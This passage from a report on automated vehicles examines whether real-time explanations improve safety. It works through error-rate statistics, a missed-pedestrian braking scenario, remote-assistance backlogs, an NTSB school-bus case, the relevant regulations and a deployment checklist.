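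If every alarm stopped the car, the needless stops could cause more crashes than the mismatches. The same judge could still filter sentences for a passenger.

A safety case needs many more checks than most researchers have made. If a random sample contains no errors, a common rule gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

**highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of checks without an error**

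The reviewer of GridDriver's explanations checked 200 frames. Even if all 200 explanations had been correct, that would only have supported a claim that fewer than 1.5% were wrong. Showing an error rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free checks, in conditions like those the car will meet. To show that explanations are faithful, each check also has to test what caused the decision.

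*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* describes five ways explainable AI can support safety: models that engineers can interpret from the start, simpler models that imitate complex ones, monitoring, additional explanations, and validation. Validation can happen before the car goes on the road, so a method that takes an hour is acceptable.

The review also found that safety standards gave little guidance on AI. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, wasn't written specifically for AI systems that learn from data. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. It requires numerical targets for each hazard but doesn't define them for AI functions. A manufacturer that cites explanations in a safety case therefore has to justify its own limit on errors.

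### When perception misses an object

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h at night, and its camera software misses a pedestrian in dark clothes 40 metres ahead. The planner receives an empty list of objects and keeps the speed constant. The screen shows "Road clear". This explanation is false, but it is consistent with the plan. It is also faithful, because the empty list is the reason the car didn't slow down.

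If the detector misses a pedestrian, an explanation that omits the pedestrian would still pass the on-board check, which compares the explanation with the saved detections. A supervisor who relies on the display would see nothing wrong, and may not see the pedestrian in dark video either.

The car will reach the pedestrian in 2.9 seconds. The table assumes hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, except in the controlled stop, and a 0.3-second delay before the car brakes by itself.

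| Safeguard | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation based on the same detections | "Road clear" gives nobody a reason to act | The car hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h |
| Driver watching the road | Sees the pedestrian and brakes after 1.5 seconds | The car stops 5 metres short |
| Driver who looks up at an alarm | Brakes after 2.72 seconds, the mean takeover time in the literature | The car hits the pedestrian at about 46 km/h |
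| Independent monitor, such as radar with its own braking software | Detects the pedestrian and brakes hard | The car stops 22 metres short |
| Controlled stop at 4 metres per second squared | Starts only if something triggers it | The car stops 12 metres short |

The alarm in the third row also has to come from an independent monitor, since the main software has not detected any danger. If a monitor can sound that alarm, it can apply the brakes at the same moment.

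The controlled stop, which engineers call a minimal-risk manoeuvre, has the same weakness. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, requires one when a failure prevents the car from driving itself. The regulation classes a missed detection as a hazard that can occur without any fault in the system. If a car misses a pedestrian, its self-checks may therefore find no fault, and it may never start the manoeuvre.

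How much a second safeguard adds depends on how often it fails at the same time as the first:

**P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(second safeguard misses, given that the detector has missed)**

Suppose the detector misses one dangerous object in 10,000, or 100 per million. An explanation written from the same detections, used as a second safeguard, would miss all 100 too. A monitor that independently misses 1% of objects would reduce the number missed by both systems to one per million. But if heavy spray causes a tenth of the detector's misses and also blinds the monitor, both miss about 11 objects per million. Making the monitor perfect in clear conditions would only reduce this to 10, so engineers would gain more by adding a sensor that works in spray.

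A drone has a harder time reaching a safe state than a road vehicle does. It can hover only as long as its battery lasts, and it needs a clear space below to land. Its operator may also be out of reach. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (Zhang, Furqan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 458 papers and found that network disconnection was the most frequently mentioned threat, with 330 mentions. That count doesn't measure how often links fail in flight, but a drone's fallback still has to work without a response from the operator.

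### Explanations as a further safeguard

The best argument for adding explanations is that people sometimes know things the vehicle's sensors don't detect, such as the real speed limit when the cameras have misread a sign. In the formula above, this knowledge makes both safeguards less likely to fail together. An explanation based on the same faulty perception can therefore be useful if it states something the person can check independently.

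Explanations can also expose a fault before it causes a crash. If a car's explanations repeatedly cite shadows as the reason for braking, engineers can correct the fault after a few harmless stops. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that explanations can contribute to the safety analysis of end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Engineers can inspect the separate parts of a modular system to find where an error began, but an end-to-end system has fewer parts they can inspect. Atakishiyev and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have examined how explanations affect safety.

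There is also a good case for explanations when the vehicle can wait. Under the EU regulation, a remote operator may not drive the car but may confirm a manoeuvre it proposes while stationary. The explanation then doesn't have to arrive in time to prevent a collision. Passengers must be able to request a controlled stop and to call a remote operator, if the car's safety concept includes one, so they can act on an explanation that reveals a mistake.

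These benefits are a reason to add explanations to a vehicle that is already acceptably safe when nobody reads them, but they don't justify removing a monitor or weakening a fallback.

### A person with seconds to act

To prevent a crash, a person has to notice the message, understand it, choose the right response and carry it out in time. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, given success at the steps before it, the person succeeds at all four only about 66% of the time. A clearer explanation mainly helps the person understand the message and choose a response. If they notice only half the messages, even perfect wording can't raise the success rate above 50%.

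The machine also influences the person supervising it. When Wang and colleagues showed drivers the objects a car had detected and its planned path, the drivers trusted the car more but did not take over significantly better when it failed. The display may therefore reassure the driver whom the designer relies on to catch errors.

A proposal by Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, listed in the vehicle regulation database GlobalAutoRegs, aims to avoid such late handovers. If too little time remains for a handover, the automated system would have to bring the car to a safe stop instead of switching itself off. It would also have to suspend films and other activities when a handover begins. Both changes would help a driver whether or not the car explained the handover.

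### Remote assistance during a power cut

Robotaxi companies already rely on people outside the car, mostly for advice. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies in February 2026 how they use remote assistants, and reported the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Tesla said its staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. All seven refused to disclose how often remote assistants help.

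Companies reported average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo gave 150 milliseconds for its assistants in the United States and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The same delay may be harmless if the car is waiting at the kerb. The report found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

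Waiting for a person to respond can take much longer than the radio delay. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The confirmation requests created a backlog, and late replies contributed to congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area and directed its cars to pull over.

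Such a backlog can grow quickly. In an invented example, ten assistants each need 15 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes for a reply. Saving 100 milliseconds on the radio link would make no practical difference to that wait, but halving requests to 30 a minute would prevent the queue from building up.

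Waymo chose to reduce the requests by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with less help. More staff can shorten a queue, but they can't answer a car that has lost its connection. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks.

The order in which assistants answer the cars may matter too. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have to free particular cars first. An assistant who sees only one car's explanation can't tell whether the car in front has to move before an answer will help.

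Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure. He called the disruption an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars. A controlled stop may be the right choice for one car, but hundreds of cars stopping at once may block an ambulance. In its account, Waymo doesn't mention what information passengers received while they waited. A message such as "Waiting for confirmation at a dark traffic light" might have reassured them, but the cars would still have blocked the junction.

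### A wrong answer about a school bus

The clearest documented case of missing information involved an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. On 12 January 2026, the car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

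The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but nobody crashed.

The car had made the right decision before it queried the assistant. Its question was short, specific and relevant to the decision, and it identified the source of the car's uncertainty, so it was quite good by the standards of the earlier sections. The exchange still led to the wrong manoeuvre because the assistant's answer was wrong.

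The NTSB hasn't determined why. Senator Markey's office asks whether the assistant had outdated video or lacked a US driving licence, but neither is established. An average delay of 150 milliseconds is unlikely to be the cause by itself, since the stop arms were out before and after the reply. A frozen or unclear picture remains possible. The licence question arises mainly from Waymo's practice overseas, but this assistant was in the United States.

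The companies assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo said its system can reject suggestions, but this car did not reject the advice it received. A car that requests help because its detections are uncertain may have no firm detection to justify overruling the answer.

The software could instead treat the two answers differently, because a mistaken "Yes" delays the car, while a mistaken "No" could kill a child. Before accepting "No", the car could require the assistant to mark the folded stop arm in a current picture, ask a second assistant, or wait until its own cameras had a clear view of the folded arm. The second assistant would add less protection if both saw the same poor picture.

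In other events, nobody has time to ask. In a separate collision in Santa Monica, according to the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The remote assistant called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb. Even with a perfect explanation, the assistant could hardly have taken part in the braking decision. At that speed, the car would have travelled more than two metres while a signal went to the assistant and back, without allowing any time to think.

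### Duties to warn, record and explain

A duty to warn people of a danger doesn't necessarily include a duty to tell them why the vehicle acted, as the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles shows. The regulation covers vehicles that operate in a set area, on a fixed route between two points, or in automated valet parking.

| Duty | When it applies | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|---|
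| Warn | The car reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle | A controlled stop and a warning to any operator |
| Warn | The car detects a major failure | An immediate signal to the occupants or operator, and to other road users |
| Warn | The car intends to make a controlled stop | A signal to occupants and other road users |
| Record | Any of 17 kinds of event, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres and requests to remote operators | The event, its reason "as appropriate", the date, time, position and software version |
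| Explain | Safe operation requires it, or there is a safety hazard | "Adequate information" for occupants, with no general duty to give the reason for a manoeuvre |

The recorded reason is for people who examine the event later, and it may be too brief to explain much. The recorded time only has to be accurate to within one second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres and may make ten new plans. The record must put events in the right order, so it can show that an emergency manoeuvre began before a collision. It doesn't have to show whether the car detected a pedestrian early enough to stop. Investigators need more detailed data to determine that.

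The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds technical rules for valet parking but leaves these duties as they were.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, applies to level 3 cars with a driver who can take over. The car must request a takeover with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a controlled stop, normally at least ten seconds after the request. The visual signal must show hands and a steering wheel, but the manufacturer can choose whether to add explanatory text.

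The global rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026 are not yet in force as a binding regulation. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they were expected to take effect in about a month. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to draft Regulation 185. It would be adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

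According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, manufacturers will have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, monitor its performance continuously and record safety data. Neither news report mentions a duty to explain manoeuvres to passengers.

The EU's AI Act has articles on transparency and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, but they don't apply directly to most cars or to unmanned aircraft under EU aviation law. Article 13 requires a system to be clear enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. Article 14 requires that people can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. The Act requires the European Commission to take these articles into account when it writes rules under the vehicle and aviation laws, so the duties of carmakers and drone manufacturers still depend mainly on those rules.

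Aviation guidance comes closest to calling for real-time explanations. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, separates explanations for developers and investigators from "operational explainability". This means giving a system's users understandable, reliable and relevant information on how it produces its results, with suitable detail and at a suitable time. The paper is guidance for companies seeking approval, not a law binding every drone operator. What counts as a suitable time depends on the task, as with the queue of drones described earlier.

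IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2021, grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 to 5. At level 3, users can ask why the system has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in another situation. The standard grades transparency separately for users, the public, certifiers, investigators and expert advisers in legal cases, so a robotaxi could score well for passengers and badly for crash investigators. A manufacturer who claims to meet the standard should say which group and level the claim covers.

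### A deployment checklist

Before a moving vehicle relies on a person, its designers can calculate the maximum delay for an explanation in the same way as they calculate the latest start for each drone in the queue. If the hazard is 12 seconds away, a slow response takes 5 seconds, the manoeuvre takes 4 and the link takes 1 in total, the explanation must reach the person within 2 seconds. A slow response could be defined as one that only one person in twenty exceeds in realistic tests.

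The checklist below applies to a robotaxi that has stopped for a school bus and requests permission to pass. The limits are invented starting points that a company would have to test and justify for its own vehicles.

| Item | What to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Who relies on the explanation, and for which decision? | A remote assistant decides whether the car may pass |
| Maximum delay | How old may the information be when someone acts on it? | The video is less than one second old, and permission expires after two seconds |
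| No explanation | What does the vehicle do if the message or picture fails? | It stays where it is, and the assistant can't approve passing without live video |
| No answer | How long does it wait, and what then? | A second assistant gets the question after 30 seconds, and the car keeps waiting |
| Wrong explanation | How often may the message name the wrong object or omit an important one? | Fewer than one in 1,000, based on 3,000 checks without an error |
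| Wrong answer | How often may a person approve a dangerous manoeuvre? | Fewer than one in 10,000, based on 30,000 test questions without an error |
| Shared failure | Which other source can expose a mistake by the main detector? | A separate camera and detector look for the stop arms |
| Overload | What happens when the whole fleet asks at once? | Staff practise with a citywide power cut and a failed phone network |
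| Recorded data | What would an investigator need? | Detections, plan, exact question, the video the assistant saw, the answer, software versions, and times to a tenth of a second |
| Withdrawal | Which result ends the use? | One approval to pass active signals suspends all such approvals until engineers find the cause |
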